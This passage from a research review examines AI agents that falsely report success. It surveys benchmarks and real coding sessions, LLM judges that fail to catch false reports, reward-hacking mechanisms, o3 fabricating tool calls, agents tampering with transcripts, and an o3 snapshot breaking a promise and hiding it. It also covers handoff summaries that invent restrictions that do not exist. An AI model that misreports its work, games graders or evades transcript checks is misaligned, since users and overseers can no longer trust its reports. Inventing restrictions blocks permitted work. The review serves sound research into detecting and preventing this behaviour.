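In the telecom tasks, false success made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks could also act on the system, for example by looking at their own phone, and so could see whether a repair had worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings worked this way, and it contained just 15 false successes.

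In the second collection, AppWorld, agents write code to carry out personal tasks such as sending payments or managing music. When an agent stops, it can record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analysed.

That figure comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now old models. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished, whatever had happened, and including them would have raised the rate. Advani also left out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing, which would have lowered it.

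False success in AppWorld was most common where it was easiest to miss. It made up 94.5% of the failures in Spotify tasks, which mostly involve looking things up, and 65.2% in Amazon tasks, where it is easy to check whether an order exists. It was also more common among failures on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest ones (70.1%). Greenblatt expects overselling where work is hard to check, and these results suggest that how hard work is to check differs from how hard it is to do.

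### Tasks that an agent cannot complete

Some researchers give agents tasks that are certain to fail, to see whether they report the failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken file reader, an attachment that lacks the necessary information, or a request to download a document that does not exist. The paper takes the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors, and applies it whenever the final report makes the run look more successful than it was, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

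On average, agents gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of tasks with a broken file reader and in 76.4% of tasks with an irrelevant attachment. In 45% of cases where the document did not exist, they invented one and saved it under the requested name without any hint that it was fake. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed a great deal. GPT-5 never hid the failure when the document did not exist, but hid it in 72.5% of tasks where only the download tool was missing.

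The agents hid failures partly because of their instructions. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. Three models that had hidden failures in 87.5% to 95% of such tasks did so in 47.5% to 72.5% once the researchers removed the format. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a test to *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* when they presented it at a machine learning conference, this time giving the agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The share of hidden failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 90% to 67.5% when the attachment was irrelevant.

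This benchmark shows how often agents hide a failure they have just run into. It can't show a bias toward optimism by itself, because the agents never succeed and so have no chance to understate a success.

### Reports from everyday programming

Tests may not resemble ordinary work, so Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. One researcher compared every report with the transcript up to that point, and a second checked the result. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

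Under their definition, a claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes, so some of these claims may have been true by luck. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them has made an unfaithful claim even if every test would have passed.

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In one case, a programmer asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch (a separate line of work within the project) and reported "Done". But the programmer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent eventually found that the request was tracking a different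 branch, in another copy of the project.

The tests and the push in that case were real. Many of the other claims also combined real work with a conclusion that the work did not support. One agent relied on a check of the previous version when it reported that a website was "deployed and healthy". Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

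Of the 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest included wrong numbers, results credited to the wrong file and mistaken explanations of a fault. These errors do not necessarily make the agent's work look better. For example, one agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were ten.

We can't read the 69.3% as a measure of bias, because users are likely to notice a feature that doesn't work and much less likely to challenge an agent for being too modest. The sample also contains only errors that the agent admitted. The 37.2% comes from reports chosen without regard to complaints, but the researchers did not separate overstatements from understatements. SWE-chat also covers only public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, and it may be missing sessions that people abandoned.

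Sorting out one of these errors took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time, though some took far longer.

According to Smyth and colleagues, a larger analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it identified. This figure doesn't measure how many sessions contained an inaccurate report. Yang and colleagues add that the share has grown over time, although this could be simply because other problems became rarer.

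Severe overselling is much less common. Researchers found it in 1.8% of 8,600 real coding sessions, some of which came from SWE-chat. A case was severe if, for example, the agent made a false claim about untested code that had gone into live use, or invented a person's approval.

### What METR and the developers report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, unusual access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Smyth and colleagues cite the report's finding that models "overclaim", along with cases in which agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. METR also found more cheating on its hardest tasks. By contrast, METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing projects that would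 take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify.

The two findings fit Greenblatt's account but don't test it directly, because hard tasks and hard-to-check tasks are not the same. The published findings may be milder than what METR saw, because the companies could withdraw from the assessment without any announcement, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question.

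Developers have begun to measure the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. In its later card for the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI acknowledges that they more often leave out known obstacles. These admissions are credible because they don't help sell the models. But the named categories all cover errors that flatter the agent, so they also leave q unmeasured.

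### Can another model spot the false reports?

People can't read every transcript, so many companies and researchers have another model judge an agent's work. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, and they did little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.0. The best result for any judge and instructions was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve it.

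The judges seem to have rated runs as less suspicious when the agent sounded confident. They did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message. When they compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted, they rated the admitted failures as more suspicious, and scored between 0.18 and 0.30. A simple program that counted words and phrases did far better. If people could review only the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, the program would catch 72% of the false successes and the best judge would catch 13%, but half of the program's alarms would be false.

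Those judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models can do much better. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports and transcripts from real coding sessions and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them. When they had it check each claim against the record, using their list of common errors, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model and how much from checking claims one at a time. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

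### Why the rates differ so widely

The figures in these studies range from 2% to more than 90%, but many measure different things. The same data can produce a high or a low rate, depending on what the researcher divides by.

| Study | One way of counting | Another way, from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, main test | 80% of incomplete reviews had a misleading report | 55% of all reviews did |
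| Smyth and colleagues, with required sub-agents | 94% of incomplete reviews | 30% of all reviews |
| Advani, airline and retail tasks | About 47% of failed runs ended in false success | About 10% of all runs did |
| Advani, telecom tasks | 3% of failed runs | 0.4% of all runs |
| Yang and colleagues | 37% of reports had at least one unfaithful claim | About 20% of all claims were unfaithful |

(The last figure is an estimate from the detector's published error rates.)

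The rate of false reports also depends on the kind of task. Guo and colleagues made every task impossible, so the agent had a failure to hide in every run. On a feasible task, an agent has a failure to hide only if it leaves something undone. A rate measured on impossible tasks therefore shows how often agents misreport when they are stuck, and it would overstate how often users with working tools receive false reports.

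Researchers also chose their cases in ways that affect the rates. OverclaimBench uses large collections of files because small ones did not reliably cause trouble, and the 69.3% figure for real coding sessions covers only claims that users had challenged. The rates also depend on the threshold, since a count of every unsupported claim will be many times higher than a count of severe ones.

For someone deciding whether to believe an agent, the most useful figure is the share of success reports that are false. In the airline and retail tasks it would be about 12%, assuming agents claimed success whenever they had succeeded. This share depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how it reports failures. Suppose an agent reports half of its failures as successes and reports every success correctly. If it fails at 60 tasks out of 100, it will report 70 successes, and 30 of them, or 43%,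 will be false. If it fails at only ten, it will report 95 successes, and five of them, or about 5%, will be false, even though it still misreports half of its failures.

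## Does training cause the optimism?

An agent that reports half of its failures as successes may have learned to do so from a grader that rewarded success and rarely caught false claims. It may instead be copying the way people write status reports, have lost track of part of its session, or have misjudged its own work. A better grader would help with the first cause but might not help with the others.

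Researchers can better distinguish these causes by changing a model's training, or its beliefs about its grader, and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Counting false reports can't separate the causes, because each of them can produce the same false report.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a grader sees little besides the agent's report. It pays 1 for a job that it accepts as complete, and a smaller amount r for a report that admits some of the work is missing. If the agent falsely claims to have finished, the grader detects this with probability d, pays nothing and deducts a penalty L. Otherwise it pays the full 1. On average, a false claim earns

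(1 − d) − dL,

and it pays better than honesty whenever this is more than r.

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 0.3 and d = 0.4. With no penalty, the false claim earns 0.6, twice as much as the honest report. The honest report would earn more if the penalty L were above 0.75. With no penalty, it would earn more if either d were above 0.7 or r were above 0.6.

When detection is rare, the penalty has to be very large. If d is 0.1, an agent with unfinished work scores higher on average by admitting it only if L exceeds 6. But a grader can also mistake a true claim for a false one. If that happens 10% of the time and the penalty is 6, an agent that has finished the work and says so averages 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, the same as it would get for calling the work incomplete. A higher penalty would teach agents to understate finished work.

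The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the software runs the model several times on the same task and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the model leaves the job unfinished in all eight attempts. In seven it admits this and scores 0.3, and in one it claims success, isn't caught and scores 1. The average is about 0.39, so the algorithm makes the false claim more likely and the admissions less likely. If the model had admitted the failure all eight times, the scores would have been equal and the algorithm would have changed nothing. Training can therefore make false claims more common only if the model already makes them occasionally.

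Real graders reward some faulty work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined training in which hidden tests scored an agent's code. In a random sample of 300 pieces of code that had passed, 87 (29%) were wrong and 97 were correct, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 116 were correct. New tests caught only about a quarter of the 87, partly because about half of the 87 came from tasks with no new tests. The graders also rejected some good work. On 29 tasks with flawed tests, 268 of 864 attempts that had scored zero passed once the researchers disregarded the faulty requirements.

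The 29% is a share of accepted work, so it doesn't measure d, the chance of detecting a false claim. These graders also ran the code. A grader that relied on the agent's description of it would presumably find false claims harder to catch.

Developers choose the value of r. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models to answer factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". With these rewards, a guess has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader accepts it more than half the time. If the reward for "I don't know" were 0, any guess with some chance of acceptance would have a higher expected reward.

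### Two ways training could go wrong

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced the overclaims they measured, though they did not test either. One is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of success but not its purpose. The grader can't reliably distinguish claimed completion from real completion, so some false claims earn full marks. An honest report of partial work may then score lower than a false report of complete work, in which case training discourages honesty. The formula above describes this mechanism.

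The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. This can happen even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose every training task is short enough for the agent to finish, and it truthfully writes "all tests pass" thousands of times. The model may have learned to finish the work and report accurately, or to do some work and then report that it is finished. Both habits earn the same score on these tasks, but on a job too long to finish, such as one with 240 files, the second produces a false report.

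A more careful grader would help with specification gaming, because raising d lowers the expected reward for false claims. It would not help with goal misgeneralization, because in that case the grader had no false claims to detect during training. To address goal misgeneralization, training needs to include tasks that the agent can't finish, so that claiming completion is distinguishable from completing the work.

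Many training methods also give one score to a whole attempt. If an agent builds a working website but claims a check it never ran, a high score reinforces the false claim along with the good code. Smyth and colleagues note that this does not inherently favour overclaiming, although it could if incomplete work earns a reward because its report looks successful. A grader may read the entire transcript and still return only one number, so a developer has to decide separately what the grader sees and which parts of the attempt it scores.

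Agents sometimes try to alter even their transcripts. In the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Training with human approval

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what can go wrong when models learn from human feedback and the evaluators see only part of the work. It defines two failures. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it was. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to make its good behaviour more visible. Both occur because training rewards the system for the impression it makes on the evaluator, so a report can mislead readers about failures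 and also describe successes in too much detail.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the worry experimentally in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. The first model's grader was a model that had learned to predict human judgements. The researchers noticed that people checked code with about two simple tests, so the second model's grader rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

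People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the questions, depending on the grader. With one of the two graders for the questions, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

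The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people were likely to try. The comparison is between the same model before and after training, so the change can't be due to anything the model learned earlier. A technique that almost perfectly detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model did no better than chance here. That fits Greenblatt's suspicion that flattering habits can develop without a plan to deceive, though the technique may simply not work in this case.

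These were small models, and they defended answers to questions instead of reporting on hours of their own work. But a busy user reading an agent's report is in much the same position as an evaluator who has three minutes to judge a persuasive argument.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct evidence from a large company's training run comes from a July 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what their grader rewards or what their developers intend. These are usually the same, so the researchers had to separate them.

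They did this by changing what the model believed. They wrote descriptions of an invented world in which the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and the researchers trained the model under study on these as ordinary text. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

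The researchers could have put the preferences in the task instructions instead, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or realized it was being tested. In one example, a model noticed a stated grader preference, treated it as a trap and did the opposite.

The researchers trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed between them. For example, one copy might learn that the grader likes single quotation marks in code and the leadership likes double ones, while the other learns the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader. The reversal is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that everyone else shared it. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it mostly identified the right one.

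Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, taken from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the later snapshots followed the grader's stylistic preferences more strongly than the earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the snapshots' preferences changed much less over the run.

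In the next experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a programming task. A supervisor asked it to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completion at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

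| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The 87% is close to how often the late snapshot broke the promise before it saw any documents. So learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, but learning that it rewards honesty nearly ended the promise-breaking. Both sets of documents lowered the early snapshot's rate far below its starting level, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty a lot.

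In one transcript, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treats any deception as a failure and reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished job. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and did not tell the user.

In a second honesty test, which is closer to record-keeping, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again made little difference to the early snapshot but a large difference to the late one.

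Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader had shifted the coding style of the original gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average. They shifted the cheating version's style by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another downloadable model, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

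These results show that, over a real training run, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers checked several other possible causes, such as later snapshots learning the documents better, and found that none adequately explained the trend. However, they studied only one training run, and the beliefs were artificial. The snapshots also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably.

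An agent that writes a progress note has usually made no promise, and its instructions may not mention a conflict between honesty and success. The experiment also measures reward-seeking, which requires the model to have some beliefs about its grader, while Greenblatt's apparent-success-seeking does not. A model that had only picked up the habit of writing cheerful reports might ignore the documents completely and still overstate what it had done.

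Newer models show signs of representing their graders too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training attempts, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader, though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its scores fell, so the representation was helping it score well.

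### OpenAI's explanation of o3

The released version of OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had completed tasks that it hadn't, or made false claims about actions it had taken. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, and gives o3 as its main example.

Smyth and colleagues read this as OpenAI blaming its graders for o3's false claims. The system card is more cautious, saying that deception can have various sources, including deceptive text that a model reads before reinforcement learning. It reports no experiment that separates these sources for o3. But OpenAI can inspect its own graders and has little to gain from blaming its own training, so its explanation deserves some weight. OpenAI also acted on this explanation by rewarding GPT-5 for admitting that it could not do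 a task. GPT-5 misled users less often than o3 in OpenAI's tests, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a commentary from outside the company, suggests that the habit may have begun because training rewarded successful tool calls and the checking software occasionally accepted an invented call as real. A few such mistakes could be enough for the model to learn to invent calls, making a rare false claim common, though this is conjecture. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* more generally attributes many kinds of unwanted behaviour to training a model to pursue several goals at once.

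### Other possible causes

#### Imitating people

Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns from human writing that includes status reports, release announcements and descriptions of software changes. People publish these mostly when the work is finished, and some will have exaggerated what they did. A model that continues such text will tend to write "done", whatever the state of the job.

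Models probably first make false claims through imitation, and training can then strengthen or weaken the tendency to make them. If imitation were the only cause of overclaiming, a model's reports should be about as optimistic after reinforcement learning as before it. But imitation can't easily explain why the models Wen and colleagues studied became more persuasive during reinforcement learning, because they had already learned from human examples. It also doesn't explain why Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader mattered more late in the run.

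#### Lost context

An agent may forget what it has done, especially after compaction. Greenblatt noticed that unfinished work was less of a problem in a model with a larger context window. But in OverclaimBench the files fitted within every proprietary model's window, and agents that had read very little, and so had not filled the window, overclaimed about as often as those that had read nearly everything.

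Models can still overlook details in their context. But an agent that had merely lost track should sometimes say it skipped files that it had read. Until researchers count such understatements, they can't rule out that forgetting plays some part.

#### Trusting a sub-agent

A lead agent may honestly pass on a sub-agent's false claim. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This might help explain why incomplete reviews were more often misleading when agents had to delegate.

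False claims from sub-agents can't be the main cause, however. Opus 5 apparently doesn't use sub-agents unless someone asks it to, yet it overclaimed in more than half of its incomplete reviews in the main test. Agents told to do everything themselves also usually wrote misleading reports. Where a sub-agent does supply the false claim, we still need to explain why the sub-agent made it.

#### Plain error

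Training can lead a model to make some false statements even without rewarding them. A model that learns to predict text will get many rare, arbitrary facts wrong because no pattern in the text leads to them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares such facts to a pet's birthday, which nobody could work out from a photograph. Whether an agent opened a particular file is a different kind of fact, because the evidence is in the agent's own tool results.

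A model may also make more false claims simply because it makes more claims. OpenAI gave this explanation in April 2025 when it compared o3 with its predecessor, o1, on factual questions, but said the cause needed more research. In a test of facts about people, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly and 33% wrongly, while o1 answered 47% correctly and 16% wrongly. If the models declined to answer the remaining questions, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

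A greater willingness to answer could itself result from training, because a grader that gives no credit for "I don't know" would encourage answering. Training may affect reports in the same way. A grader who likes thorough reports may reward long lists of completed work, and an agent that writes them will get more items wrong than one that writes two lines.

The innocent mistakes that Dai describes are harder to dismiss. An agent can sincerely report that a faulty proof or a broken program is correct, and training may make this more common if people and graders reward work that looks right. But this kind of error doesn't explain a false claim to have read a file, because an agent that never opened the file can't have misjudged its contents.

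### Hard tasks and easy ones

If agents falsely claim success because real success takes more effort, false claims should be more common on hard tasks, which take more work to complete but no more to report as finished. Smyth and colleagues make this argument and cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks. But Advani found the reverse pattern in AppWorld, where false success made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

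Part of the conflict may come from how researchers count. Advani's figures are shares of failed runs, and agents fail more often at hard tasks. Suppose they fail at 10 of 100 easy tasks and 50 of 100 hard ones. With these invented failure rates, Advani's percentages give about 9 false claims on the easy tasks and 35 on the hard ones. A user would then receive more false reports about hard tasks, even though agents admit a larger share of their failures on them.

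METR and Advani also measured different behaviour. Cheating means getting a score by breaking the task's rules, which an agent has little reason to do when it can succeed properly. A false success is a claim of success that turns out to be wrong, and an agent can make one without cheating.

False claims on easy and hard tasks seem to have different causes, judging by how many calls the agents made to the apps. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. They may have stopped early because they thought they had finished, which looks more like carelessness. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51 against 34. That is closer to Greenblatt's account, in which an agent struggles with a job and then presents it as done. Call counts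 alone can't establish either explanation.

Task difficulty is a poor test of whether training causes the optimism, because a model that had learned to look successful could make false claims both on easy tasks, where it can stop early, and on hard ones, where it has no better option.

### A comparison that would settle it

Training probably contributes to the optimism, but the evidence doesn't show how much. To find out, researchers could train several copies of one model for the same number of steps, varying only the grader or the mix of tasks.

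| Copy | Tasks in training | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| A | No further training | Nothing |
| B | Some that the agent can't finish | The report only |
| C | The same tasks as B | The report against the transcript and the finished work |
| D | Only tasks that the agent can finish | The same as C |

Comparing A with B would show whether a grader that sees only reports makes those reports more optimistic. Comparing B with C would show whether letting the grader see the evidence prevents this, and comparing C with D would test for goal misgeneralization. If D overclaimed on unfinishable tasks and C did not, the cause would be the choice of training tasks, because the same careful grader scored both.

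The copies might differ in ability after training, so a fair test should not depend on how much work each one completes. The researchers could give every copy the same 400 recorded sessions, half finished and half unfinished, and ask it to write a report on each. They could count how often it called unfinished work finished and how often it called finished work unfinished. If training on reports alone causes optimism, B should make the first error much more often than A or C, without a similar rise in the second. If imitation, forgetting or plain error is the main cause, all four copies should make similar mistakes.

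*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) made this kind of comparison with agents that search the web. One agent was rewarded only for the right final answer. It learned to work from the last few clues in a question without checking the rest, and it cited fewer pages than the model had before reinforcement learning. A second agent, which was also rewarded for meeting detailed criteria and citing evidence, cited more pages than the original model. Changing the reward therefore changed how thoroughly the agents worked. The researchers measured thoroughness, not false claims, but the same design would work for reports if the grader also checked whether each agent had done what it said.

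## Do the same pressures reach notes that agents write for themselves?

Most of the published error rates, including those from Smyth and colleagues, are for final reports. An agent that misleads its user might still keep accurate notes for itself. But the same model writes both the reports and the notes, and it may have learned only one way of describing its work.

An agent might write the note "step 4 done, tests pass" while a test for step 4 still fails. Whether training discourages that note depends on what happens to it next. The agent may rely on it later in a scored task, a grader may read it, or it may never affect a score.

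### When a later score depends on the note

Suppose the agent is in training and compaction has removed its earlier history, so it continues from the note. It builds step 5 on the broken step 4, the final tests fail, and the attempt scores 0. In another attempt, the agent writes "step 4 done, one test fails", fixes the fault later, and scores 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the accurate note more likely, even though the agent has no reputation to protect.

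Researchers already train agents' summaries on the final result of the task. In *AutoCompact* (2026), a programming agent decides when to compact its history. Its code, its decisions to compact and its summaries are all trained only on whether the final code passes the tests. *CompactionRL* (2026) also trains summaries on the final result, and reports that changing only the model that writes them greatly affects the agent's performance. Crosley writes in a personal blog post, *Context Compaction Is Becoming a Training Objective*, that the method is now part of training for the next open GLM model.

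Training pushes notes toward accuracy, but the signal is noisy. Suppose a false note lowers the chance of success only from 60% to 50%, because the agent often notices the error later. In a group of eight attempts, four contain the false note and four the accurate one. By chance, the four with the false note will succeed more often in about 26% of such groups, and training on those groups will favour the false note. Training reliably favours the accurate note only over many groups. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) describes the same difficulty: a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, so the final score is weak evidence of the quality of any one summary.

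RECAP therefore also scores each summary directly. The software compares what the model would do next given the summary with what it would do given the full history. The penalty for a summary is

D = Σ KL(predictions with the summary ‖ predictions with the full history),

where the sum covers every token of the agent's actions until the next compaction. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the full history would have led the agent to repair step 4 but the note sends it on to step 5, D is large. RECAP also trains the later actions to match what the model would have done with the full history. With a small model, it beat training on the final score alone by 4.6 percentage points on a web research test and 4.3 on a programming test.

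Those gains don't show that the summaries contained fewer false statements. D rewards a summary for preserving the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't penalise the false note if the model would have ignored the failing test even with the full history.

Training on the final score has a similar gap, because a false note about step 4 lowers the score only if the final tests cover step 4. Suppose the repair is hard, so an agent that reads the accurate note and stops to repair the fault succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that reads the false note skips the repair and would succeed 90% of the time if the final tests never caught the fault. If they catch it with probability c, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − c), which is more than 0.6 whenever c is below one third. This training therefore rewards notes for raising the score, which favours accuracy only where the grader checks what the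 notes describe.

Some of OpenAI's training summaries seem to fit this pattern. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports that OpenAI found summaries with instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's. An agent that leaves itself an instruction to hide a failure must have some record of the failure, so its notes may be more candid than its reports. The figures don't show which part of training produced the instructions.

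### When a grader reads the note

If a grader reads the progress file and can't check it, a false "tests pass" can earn a reward there just as it can in a report. But the next session may also need the note, which gives the agent a conflicting reason to be accurate. An agent could satisfy both readers with a line such as "step 4 done, see test file for follow-up", which suggests to a hurried grader that the step is finished and warns a careful successor that work remains.

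Grading can also make notes better. Chu reports that, according to OpenAI, improved grading for alignment lowered the rate of the flagged summaries in later training runs. But a model could also learn to word such instructions so that the grader misses them.

### When no score depends on the note

In ordinary use, training is usually over and nobody scores the notes, so nothing rewards or corrects a false one. What the agent writes then depends on habits it already has. Because a progress note looks much like a short report, if training has made "all tests pass" a common way to end a report, the phrase could easily turn up in a note that only the agent will read.

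The evidence for this kind of carry-over is indirect. OpenAI says that shortcuts a model learns in training can sometimes generalize to worse behaviour in use. In a separate experiment, described on its alignment blog, OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in a small fraction of a model's training and reports that alignment improved more broadly. Neither result concerns notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) is more relevant. It uses 1,600 tasks to test whether agents write a user's claims into their own notes and then treat those claims as trusted in a later chat. Only the notes carry over from the earlier chat. Models are known to agree too readily in their replies, and here they can do the same in their notes, though an agent that writes down a false claim may simply have believed it.

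To test this directly, a researcher could give a model the same half-finished session many times and change only who it is told will read its account. If the model wrote "tests pass" as often in a private note as in a report to the user, its reporting habit would have carried over to the notes it writes for itself. A lower rate in the private note would mean that it was adjusting its account to the reader.

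### Mistaken rules in handoff notes

Chu tested whether agents' summaries misstate what the agents are allowed to do. The agents, small open-weight models, worked on invented office and programming tasks, and a ledger listed which actions needed approval. At compaction, each agent wrote a summary, and a successor (usually the same model) continued with only that summary. A program flagged some summaries as suspicious, and two copies of a Claude model then checked them.

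On a new set of tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's stated a restriction that did not exist. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the unflagged summaries. Both models erred more often toward caution, which we would not expect if agents always made things sound better than they were. But misstating what is allowed is different from overstating success, and the tasks may have offered more chances to invent a restriction than a permission.

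Many of the false restrictions started as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often in a remark such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". The summary then turned the guess into a requirement. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval", with one that specified where such requirements come from. On new tasks, this reduced the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 1.8% to 0.3%, without any reward or penalty for the writer.

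### Agents that grade their own past work

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies notes that are much closer to "tests pass". Some agents learn without retraining by storing each finished task with their answer and a score for how well it went. When a similar task comes up, they look up the old answers and tend to trust those with high scores. In ordinary use, there is often no correct answer to check against when the agent stores its own, so the agent or a related model supplies the score.

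The researchers first asked models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers did not judge the true answers the same way for every model.

They then tested an agent on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers by writing a database query. For each new question, the agent looked up the four most similar past ones. It marked 76% of its wrong queries as correct (p = 0.76) and 10% of its correct queries as wrong (q = 0.10). The records it kept for its own use were therefore clearly biased toward optimism. The main studies of final reports did not measure both rates.

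This doesn't show that training caused the bias. The agent could not see the right answer, so it may have missed its mistakes. An agent that usually writes "correct" without much checking would also produce the same pattern.

Inflated scores also led to new errors. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the old answers it looked up were falsely marked correct, and 61% wrong when all of them were. Accuracy fell with worse memories among simple and difficult questions alike, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the result. If these bad memories had caused no further mistakes, the share of trusted queries that were wrong would have been

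(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) ≈ 28%.

Asadolahi and colleagues predicted 45% once they included the feedback from old errors to new ones, and the actual share was 42%.

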